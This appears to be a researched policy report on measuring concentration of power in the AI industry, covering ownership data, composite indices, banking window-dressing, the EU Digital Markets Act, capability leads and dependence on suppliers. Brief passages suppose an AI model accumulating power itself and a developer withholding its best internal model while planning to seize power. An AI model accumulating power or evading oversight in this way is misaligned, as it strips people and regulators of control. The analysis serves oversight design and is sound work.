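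Vitali and colleagues found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the multinationals' revenue. At the centre was a core of about 1,300 companies that owned each other's shares, directly or through chains of ownership. About three-quarters of the core were financial companies. Within the core, 147 multinationals held nearly 40% of the control over the multinationals' revenue. They called the core's top holders an economic "super-entity".

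The main criticism is that many of these companies were managing other people's money. The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam told *New Scientist* in 2011 that the analysis equated ownership with control, although fund managers may not direct the companies whose shares they hold. Vitali and colleagues acknowledged the dispute and that nobody had shown the core acting as a bloc, but replied that the top holders were at least in a position to exert considerable control. Lehman Brothers was 34th on their list of top holders and went bankrupt the year after the date of the data, which casts doubt on how much control that position gave. The study is good evidence that ownership was extremely concentrated, but it doesn't establish that 147 companies could secure the outcomes they wanted.

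### When the same funds own the competitors

Shareholders might also influence companies they don't control. A fund that owns equal parts of two airlines gains little if one takes passengers from the other by cutting fares. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested whether such shared ownership affects prices in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018).

Azar and his colleagues used a modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds a term for shared ownership to the ordinary measure of market concentration. If two airlines each have half of a route, the ordinary HHI is 5,000. If the same funds own both airlines in the same proportions, the modified HHI is 10,000, as if there were one airline. On American routes, the extra term was more than ten times the increase in HHI that competition authorities then presumed to be harmful. Azar and his colleagues compared fares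 on the same routes over time and estimated that common ownership had raised them by 3% to 7%. They also studied BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares, and again found higher fares.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. They found that the correlation came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the modified index and which fares can affect, and not from ownership. A 2021 study by Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson also found that breakfast cereal makers set prices as if they ignored their owners' stakes in competitors. Defenders of the theory plausibly argue that common owners give managers weaker incentives to compete, but the effect on prices remains unsettled.

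A tripwire can't depend on economists settling the debate over common ownership. Common ownership would also be a poor trigger because it would have set off the tripwire for most large American companies before ChatGPT was released. Jan Fichtner and colleagues found in 2017 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together were the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies.

### Who has invested in AI developers

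Common ownership in AI is unusual because several of the large shareholders are also suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three sell computing power or chips. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) notes that Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips.

| Investor | Developer | Stake | Other ties |
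|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% | Rents it computing power |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | Supplies chips and funding, and competes with it |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | about $1 billion of stock | Supplies equipment and offers loans |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% | Rents it computing power and sells its models |

Even these percentages may not be comparable or current. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%, so the cap and the projected 14.7% presumably measure different things. The figure for Microsoft, from *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), matches the stake announced in October 2025 and may be out of date, because OpenAI has sold more shares since then.

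The stakes are also a poor measure of influence. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was slightly larger than the nonprofit foundation's 26%, but the foundation appoints the board. A supplier's influence is more likely to come from its contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Anthropic can use Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, a form of loan, to pay its rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. Zinner points out that Broadcom could therefore lend Anthropic some of the money Anthropic pays for Broadcom's equipment.

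Such circular deals distort the investment figures. If a supplier lends a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it on the supplier's chips, AI investment and chip sales both rise by $10 billion, although no money has come in from outside.

Suppliers can also depend on an AI company. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, while Mowshowitz put all of its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A customer with commitments that large can cause its suppliers serious trouble if it fails to pay. Anyone trying to work out who has power over whom would learn more from the cancellation and default terms than from the shareholder register.

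### What the autumn 2026 crash did to the numbers

Market value has an advantage over these contracts because anyone can look it up. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 tested whether it tracks power. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the PHLX Semiconductor index of 30 chip companies lost 25.26% in October and November. Control of the industry did not change comparably, since the companies kept their factories, customers and voting structures. Nvidia also reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, according to *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026).

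Individual companies' shares of market value were just as erratic. Nvidia's stock fell by 25.45% in November and Broadcom's by only 0.55%, so Broadcom's value relative to Nvidia's rose by about a third. Its relative power is very unlikely to have risen that much.

This is because share prices depend on expected profits. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) attributes the crash to doubts about AI revenue, citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. President Trump blamed the crash on the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. On either account, investors' expectations changed while the distribution of power stayed much the same. The contrast was sharper in an earlier case that Baker observed in China, where AI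 stocks fell by 40% even as Chinese AI was taking a growing share of the world market.

Control of Nvidia appeared to change in November, but share prices would not have helped in tracking it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a personal scandal that raised national security concerns. The board rejected his offer to return, then reversed itself and reinstated him 11 days after he had left. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the unanimous vote followed input from senior American officials. Trump had lobbied the board, and he told CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important", as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). He may be exaggerating, and the scandal probably caused part of Nvidia's fall in November, which makes that month a less clean test. But if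 he is even half right, he tipped the board's decision without needing to own any shares.

A threshold based on market value, which one EU law already includes among its triggers, would also switch on and off as the market rose and fell. The chip index began 2026 at 7,083, peaked at 14,635 in June and ended November at 9,439. It would have passed a threshold of 10,000 on the way up and fallen back below it in November. A crash could therefore switch off the trigger while power was becoming more concentrated. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb competitors weakened by a crash, as happened with the railways.

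### Keeping capital out of sight

A company can reduce its measured capital by putting assets into a separate financing vehicle. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build the Hyperion data centre for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%, but Meta leases the whole site. Meta disclosed the arrangement, but a measure of ownership would still assign most of Hyperion to a firm that doesn't develop AI.

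Before 2003, American accounting rules generally let a company leave a special-purpose entity off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the entity's capital. Enron used such entities to hide debt, and some of them failed to meet even the 3% test. After Enron collapsed, the standard-setters added a test based on who directs the entity and who bears its losses. That test is a better model for AI oversight than a fixed threshold for capital, but applying it requires someone to read the contracts.

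Owners can also hide their shares, so an ownership tripwire would work less well against people who try to avoid it. An investor at the top of a chain can hold her shares through a trust or a company in a country that keeps ownership secret. Britain requires companies to name anyone with more than 25% of their shares or votes, so four relatives with 25% each could stay off the register unless officials proved that they were acting together. In March 2025, the United States exempted its own companies from reporting their ultimate owners.

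Private developers can also influence their own valuations. If an investor pays $1 billion for 1% of a company, the usual headline value is $100 billion, even when those shares come with protections that the other 99% lack. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated the fair value of 135 highly valued American start-ups and found in 2020 that headline values were 48% higher on average. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could keep its headline value down by raising money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. Anthropic used such notes before it went public, apparently for ordinary reasons. Mowshowitz explains that the notes became more expensive to settle as the company's value rose, so its accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion. Until such notes convert, their holders can have a claim on a large part of a developer without appearing among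 its shareholders.

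## Can one index combine several kinds of power?

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but its shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Anthropic's founders control the votes, but the company rents its chips. An indicator that captures one of these positions misses the other. One possible response is to scale, weight and combine several indicators into a single score, called a composite index. The United Nations ranks countries by human development this way, and bank regulators use such a score to decide how much extra capital the largest banks must hold.

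### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest design of this kind for AI. It treats power as a relation between two actors, so a company has power over a particular university or government rather than power in general. Actor A has power over actor B if A's wishes move B's behaviour in the direction A wants. This is close to Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance, but it requires the analyst to name who gives way.

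Each power relation has several dimensions, most of which the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957. Suppose A is a cloud company and B is a developer that rents A's chips.

- Bases are the resources A can draw on, here its data centres. They have no effect until A uses them.
- Means are the ways A can use those resources, such as threatening not to renew B's contract.
- Scope is the part of B's behaviour that A can affect, such as where B sells its models.
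- Degree is how far A can change the probability of a particular action. If the chance that B sells only through A's cloud is 20% without pressure and 70% with it, the degree is 50 percentage points.
- Costs are what A pays to apply the pressure and what B pays in response.

Kim and colleagues describe the cost to B in two very different ways, as the cost of complying and as the cost of refusing. If B can easily obey a demand but would be ruined by refusing it, A is very powerful. The cost of refusing is more useful for a tripwire because it bears directly on whether anyone can still resist.

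The design starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations. Each relation has six entries (costs count twice), for a total of 72. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise the total to 156 relations and 936 entries. Many of those entries would need several indicators.

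They recommend choosing the indicators with a version of the Delphi method. Experts from all four groups answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because some participants will have power over others, as a company does over an academic whose research it funds. But anonymity doesn't solve the problem that technology companies would help choose the indicators that measure them. One example in the paper, counting an actor's press releases to gauge its influence over the political agenda, would be very easy to game.

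Kim and colleagues designed the index but calculated no values, and nobody appears to have published any by December 2026. They do offer a preliminary judgement that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are changes in bases, or resources. The framework was meant to go beyond resources, but the available data are about them. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also strengthen the other groups just as much.

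The choice of actors also limits what the index could detect. If the fictional Apex AI bought its largest rival, an index that treats the technology sector as one actor would miss the change, because the sector as a whole would be no more powerful. The definition covers only relations among human actors, so the index would also miss an AI model that accumulated power itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) instead counts AI, the state, enterprises and people as actors, each of which can hold five kinds of power.

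### Indicators of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) want to measure how much influence people in general still have, regardless of who or what is gaining it.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Official statistics |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | None in national accounts |
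| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes; AI spending without supervision | No regular series |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | Samples of web pages |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Surveys, mostly on how common they are |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Computable from published laws |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security services | Scattered, and often secret |
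| Politics | Whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Expert ratings of countries |

The data are best for things that statisticians already counted before modern AI, but sources define even these differently. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that labour's share of American GDP has been around 60% for over a century, well above the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest figure for labour's share of business output.

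The cultural figures are patchier. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but found that people had written most of the articles that ranked well in Google's search results. The share of articles written by AI is therefore a poor guide to what people read. The nonprofit Common Sense Media found that year that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but this reveals little about how much those companions influence them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for such influence in real conversations with chatbots, though it distinguishes a person's disempowerment in a particular situation from the more permanent, structural kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

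Nobody collects the indicators closest to the feared outcome, such as who makes corporate decisions. Some of these gaps look fixable. For example, payment companies could probably report how much AI agents spend without supervision if a law required agents to identify themselves. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, has started to gather indicators of this kind in one place.

Better data would still not settle what threshold should trigger action. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers don't yet know the points beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised, so none of their indicators has a set value that would trigger action.

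### From many indicators to one score

A 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre divides building an index into ten steps. The two that determine most of the arithmetic are normalising the data, and then weighting and aggregating it.

Normalising puts indicators with different units on a common scale. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest actor 0 and the highest 1:

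scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. If the highest figure is scaled to 1 and the lowest to 0, Anthropic scores (1.19 − 0.62) / (1.74 − 0.62) = 0.51. If OpenAI then tripled its compute while the others stayed the same, Anthropic's score would fall to 0.12, but OpenAI's would still be 1. With this scaling, the leader's score can't show it pulling further ahead, which is what a tripwire is meant to detect. Fixed end points or shares of a world total avoid the problem.

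An index's weights determine how much each indicator counts. Suppose an actor scores 0.9 for economic power, 0.5 for political power and 0.1 for military power. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give it an overall score of 0.70, while reversing the weights gives it 0.30. A tripwire set at 0.5 would fire under the first weighting but not the second, and no experiment can establish which weights are right.

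Aggregating combines the weighted scores. Compare the same actor with a balanced one that scores 0.5 on everything, using equal weights.

| Method | Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic mean (square root of the average square) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With an arithmetic mean, a strength can make up for a weakness, so the two actors tie. A geometric mean penalises imbalance. That suits human development, where good schools don't compensate for early death, and the United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010. It suits power badly, because a company with no army would score 0 however much else it controlled. A quadratic mean gives extra weight to high scores because it squares them, just as the HHI gives extra weight to large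 firms by squaring market shares.

Choosing between them requires an assumption about how power works. If an actor needs money, political support and force all at once to take over, the geometric mean is reasonable. If enough of one can be used to gain the others, the highest score matters most.

The choice of average can change a country's rank substantially, as one pilot shows. In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues used 117 indicators to rate how vulnerable 27 countries are to AI weakening their democracies. Scores ran from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. The ranking barely changed when they tried other ways of scaling, weighting and filling gaps in the data. But when they replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric one, New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because it does relatively badly on polarisation.

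Snell and colleagues also leave an indicator out of a country's score if that country has no data for it. This is a fair choice for a pilot with patchy data. In an index with penalties, the same rule would reward secrecy. An actor with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 could cut its average from 0.5 to 0.3 by withholding the figures behind the 0.9.

### Does power add up?

The political scientist David Baldwin raises a more basic objection, which Kim and colleagues largely accept. He argues that power over different people and different matters cannot be added together. One company might be able to make a thousand start-ups rewrite their software, while a ministry can make one company stop exporting chips. To say which has more power, we would need a common measure. Prices provide one for traded goods, but power has no observable market price.

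Kim and colleagues respond by proposing an index with a set of numbers for each relation, a wider profile of each actor, and a written report on the details. Like Aoki's competition dashboard, this keeps the parts visible. But it gives up some of the simplicity they praise in the HHI and the Human Development Index, which each reduce a complicated idea to a single number. They also don't treat equality as the target. They say governments should have more power than companies to make regulations, so a large disparity may be healthy.

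Baldwin's objection to adding different kinds of power into a total seems right, but actors can still use one kind to gain another. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its economic power to influence policy and culture. An actor just below separate thresholds for money, votes and compute could therefore be more dangerous than one that crosses only one of them. A combined score is probably best used to flag such actors for investigation, alongside separate thresholds for each kind of power.

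### What banks did near the cut-off

The closest working model is in banking. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, regulators wanted banks whose failure could bring down others to hold extra capital. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on their size, complexity, cross-border activity, connections to other institutions, and how hard they would be to replace.

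The Bank for International Settlements' *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* explains the calculation. A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 2% of the sample's exposures scores 200 for size. The Committee caps the replaceability score at 500 and then averages the five category scores. Once its average reaches 130, a bank must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises to 1.5% at 230 and in steps above that.

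Suppose a bank scores 200, 180, 160, 700 and 110. The cap reduces the 700 to 500, so the average is 230 and the capital requirement is 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. If the bank trims its complexity score from 110 to 105, the average drops to 229 and the requirement to 1%. For a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is €5 billion less capital.

Regulators took most of the measurements at the end of the year, so a bank only had to look smaller on that date. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, followed large international banks for eight years. The systemically important banks cut their exposures about twice as strongly as the others at year-end, then increased them about twice as strongly in January. The pattern was strongest among banks that were close to a threshold or already faced a high requirement.

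The reasons all banks have to shrink their books in December don't fully explain the pattern. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* compares banks bound by the global score with banks that faced a higher domestic requirement and so would not have benefited from a lower global score. The second group shrank less on average. The scoring rules account for around half of the year-end fall in over-the-counter derivatives, or about €30 trillion of contracts. Without the temporary cuts, up to 13 banks in the EU would have faced tougher treatment in at least one year.

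The score still had some use, because the manipulation was sharpest near the thresholds and supervisors can overrule the arithmetic to move a bank up or down. But correcting the problem took a very long time. The Committee set the cut-off using data from the end of 2012. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* describes its later proposal to use averages over the year. The Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026) reports that the Committee published its final amendments only in October 2026. The Federal Reserve proposed averages for some American indicators and smaller jumps between steps in March 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that it was still finalising the rules in December.

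From the start, an AI power index should average a developer's compute over the year and increase obligations gradually with the score. Without averaging, a developer could lower its year-end score by returning rented chips to a cloud company for the last week of December. Gradual obligations would also mean developers gain less by dipping just below a threshold.

AI regulators should not copy the cap in the Basel design. Under it, a company that was completely irreplaceable but scored nothing in the other four categories would get 500 / 5 = 100 points, which is below the cut-off. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is close to that description.

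### When the scorekeeper changes the data

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index failed differently. From 2003 the Bank rated countries on how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company, and it eventually ranked 190 economies. A low rank carried no automatic penalty, but governments cared a great deal about their position. India's government set a goal of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. An American aid agency used some of the underlying indicators to decide which countries could receive grants.

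China was about to fall from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition, but staff changed its data and it stayed at 78th. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, concluded in 2021 that the staff had acted under pressure from aides to the Bank's president and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. The Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries at the time, and China's support mattered. Georgieva, who by 2021 led the International Monetary Fund, denied wrongdoing, and the Fund's board kept her in the job. WilmerHale also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

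Rankings could also change without tampering. Chile's moved between 25th and 57th over about a decade, falling under a socialist president and rising under a conservative one. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the rankings in 2018 and found that the swings came almost entirely from changes in the Bank's method. An outside review found no political manipulation, but people who saw their country drop couldn't easily have known that.

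The World Bank depended on the countries it scored, and an AI power index could easily end up in the same position. Kim and colleagues would like an established project such as Stanford's AI Index to host theirs, but the AI Index's past supporters include Google and OpenAI. A safer host would take no money from anyone it rates, publish its raw data so that outsiders can recalculate every score, and show old and new results side by side whenever it changes its method.

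The World Bank's replacement index, *Business Ready*, has published scores for separate areas since 2024 without combining them into an overall ranking.

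## Which measures could trigger action against a developer?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is probably the closest law in force to a tripwire for a technology company's power. Under it, European regulators impose duties on technology companies that pass certain published thresholds. The law applies to gatekeepers, companies that other businesses have to go through to reach their customers.

### The EU's gatekeeper test

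A gatekeeper has to meet three conditions. The European Commission presumes that a company meets each one if it passes the matching threshold.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway to customers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
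| Entrenched and durable position | Both user figures in each of the last three years |

The company measures itself against the thresholds and has two months to report that it has passed them. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. The thresholds mostly determine who has the burden of proof. A company that passes them can rebut the presumption by showing that its case is exceptional, as Apple did for iMessage and Microsoft did for Bing and the Edge browser. ByteDance argued that TikTok was challenging the established platforms and had no entrenched position, but an EU court rejected this in 2024. The Commission can also investigate and designate a company that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system.

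A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above competitors' products, and it must let users take their data elsewhere. It must also tell the Commission about every digital company it plans to buy, including those too small to meet ordinary merger thresholds. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. After three infringement decisions in eight years, the Commission can ban further acquisitions or order the company to sell part of its business. The Act also forbids companies from splitting up a service to stay below the gatekeeper thresholds.

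### ChatGPT and the cloud companies

ChatGPT easily passes one of these thresholds, 45 million monthly users. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under a different law that also uses that number, the Digital Services Act. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit and Roblox passed the threshold too, with 57.2 million and 46.6 million users. The resulting duties mostly concern scrutiny. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risk assessments, mitigation measures, independent audits, data access and transparency reports.

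The 159.1 million figure includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation leaves out the part of ChatGPT that holds conversations. OpenAI decides how often ChatGPT searches the web before it answers, so the company has some control over the figure.

The August decision did not make OpenAI a gatekeeper. The DMA covers search engines and virtual assistants, and ChatGPT might qualify as either, but the three-year condition delays any presumption that OpenAI is a gatekeeper. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU search users for the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million for the next six months. Its first full year above 45 million was therefore probably 2025, so the presumption could not apply before early 2028.

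In June 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure were gatekeepers, although they too fell short of the numerical criteria. They are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The user threshold suits services that consumers use directly, but a cloud company may reach most of its millions of users through other firms. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* lists unbundling and mandatory interoperability among the rules the Commission could enforce once the companies are designated. Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reports that the decision was still in draft at the start of October, with designation planned for November.

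A more basic limitation is that the DMA counts customers, so it can miss strong influence over a small group. The fictional Apex AI, for example, had its most important influence over a council of nine people.

### British and American tests

Britain relies less on numbers. Since 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. A company is eligible only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The authority must then find that the company has a position of strategic significance and substantial market power that is entrenched, based on an assessment looking at least five years ahead. One way to establish strategic significance is to show that the company can influence how other firms behave, which is a much closer measure of power than a count of users.

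The authority can then write rules for that company alone, and can even order it to sell a business. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in search. The decision covered the AI-written summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. The British test could in principle catch an AI developer earlier than the European one because it is based on a company's expected future position, but it depends on officials' forecasts, and outsiders can't tell when a company meets it.

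American statutes set no market-share threshold for a monopoly, so courts use rules of thumb. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. Courts have since rarely found monopoly power below 50%, and a share above about 70% usually makes a strong case if new competitors can't easily enter. Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales would be high enough, but no developer comes close on the available data.

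A high share isn't illegal by itself, though. The government must also prove that the company gained or kept its monopoly by excluding competitors, not just by having a better product. Apex pulled ahead by automating its own research, so it might not have broken any rule. The American test is designed to punish misconduct, which makes it a poor fit for a danger that can arise without misconduct.

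### How far ahead is the leader?

The time others take to match a developer's best model is a more direct measure of the danger. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025 and averaged eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

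Eight points in four months is two points a month, so Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in early November was worth about two and a half months. This conversion is rough, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans 6.9 points, or almost three and a half months at the same rate, so noise would often trigger a tripwire set at a three-month lead.

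A lead measured in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so a given gap in points now corresponds to about half as many months. Suppose a leader automates its research and gains six points a month instead of two. If its rivals stay four months behind, the gap in points grows from 8 to 24. A regulator would need to track the lead in both months and points.

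The lag of open-weight models also helps show whether people can still do without the leading developer. A government in a dispute with that developer can use an open-weight model that is four months behind, provided it has the chips to run it. But this option depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. If they stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month.

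There is no obvious point at which a lead becomes dangerous. Some developer is always ahead, and most leads in AI have been short. A trigger might require a developer to stay, say, a year ahead of its nearest competitor for two consecutive quarters. These figures are arbitrary, but a condition like this would at least exclude a developer that happened to release its model first.

### Models that stay inside

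These comparisons use public models, but developers have better ones. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed an unreleased model from November.

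The gap between internal and released models affects a developer's power because nobody outside the company can use, test or prepare for the models it hasn't released. Staff can use an internal model to speed up research, look for weaknesses in other people's software, or plan the company's strategy. A company planning to seize power would have strong reasons not to release its best model.

A developer may have a large gap between its internal and public models because it tests new models carefully before release. If regulators penalised a large gap, they would reward developers for releasing models early, which is close to the opposite of what most safety researchers want. A developer could also shrink the measured gap by selling its best model to a few customers at a very high price. The gap is therefore a reasonable trigger for questions, such as who inside the company is using the model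 and for what, but not for a release deadline.

California's SB 53 already requires some disclosure from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The compute threshold is starting to look dated, however. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations per training run, and often far less. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still exceed the threshold. Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that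 laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as developers found other ways to improve their models.

### When a government can't change supplier

If a ministry runs its benefits system, intelligence analysis and legal drafting on one company's models, the company can make demands that the ministry can't easily refuse. This dependence is much closer to power over someone than a benchmark score is, and officials can roughly measure it. For each critical function, they can compare how long they could tolerate an outage with how long they would need to switch suppliers. An agency that can survive 3 days without its AI system but needs 90 to replace it is exposed for 87 days.

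In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon got six months to phase them out. The episode shows that the government and a developer can depend on each other, since the government could retaliate against a company whose technology it was still using.

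Financial regulation offers a working model. European banks and insurers have to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave each important supplier. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure would hurt the whole financial system, taking into account how hard each would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which they can now inspect directly. Governments could do the same for their own AI contracts without anyone's permission.

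Developers would find such a trigger fairly hard to game because their customers hold the data. But officials may understate how much they depend on a developer, out of embarrassment or to avoid paying for a second supplier. Intermediaries can also hide this dependence, as when a ministry buys from five software firms that all use the same model. The register would therefore have to record which model each product uses.

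### Thresholds that developers propose

OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest", but OpenAI's safety framework sets no threshold for this. The April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework from later that year added harmful manipulation, which at least concerns power over what people believe, while Meta's covered cyberattacks and weapons. Of the four companies, Anthropic seems to have come closest, with a threshold for automated research that mentions the global balance of power. But that threshold depends on what a model can do, so Anthropic could buy its largest competitor without triggering it.

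On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits also concern models rather than companies, and they could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

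loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Loss is an attractive measure because it is a single number, developers already calculate it, and it improves when algorithms improve, unlike a count of chips. Even Anthropic's Kaplan calls it "an excellent research tool" because it helps forecast how strong a model will be.

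His reply on 4 December nevertheless includes figures that count against a limit on loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's own chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A tripwire based on that chart would not have triggered while OpenAI's models learned to reason.

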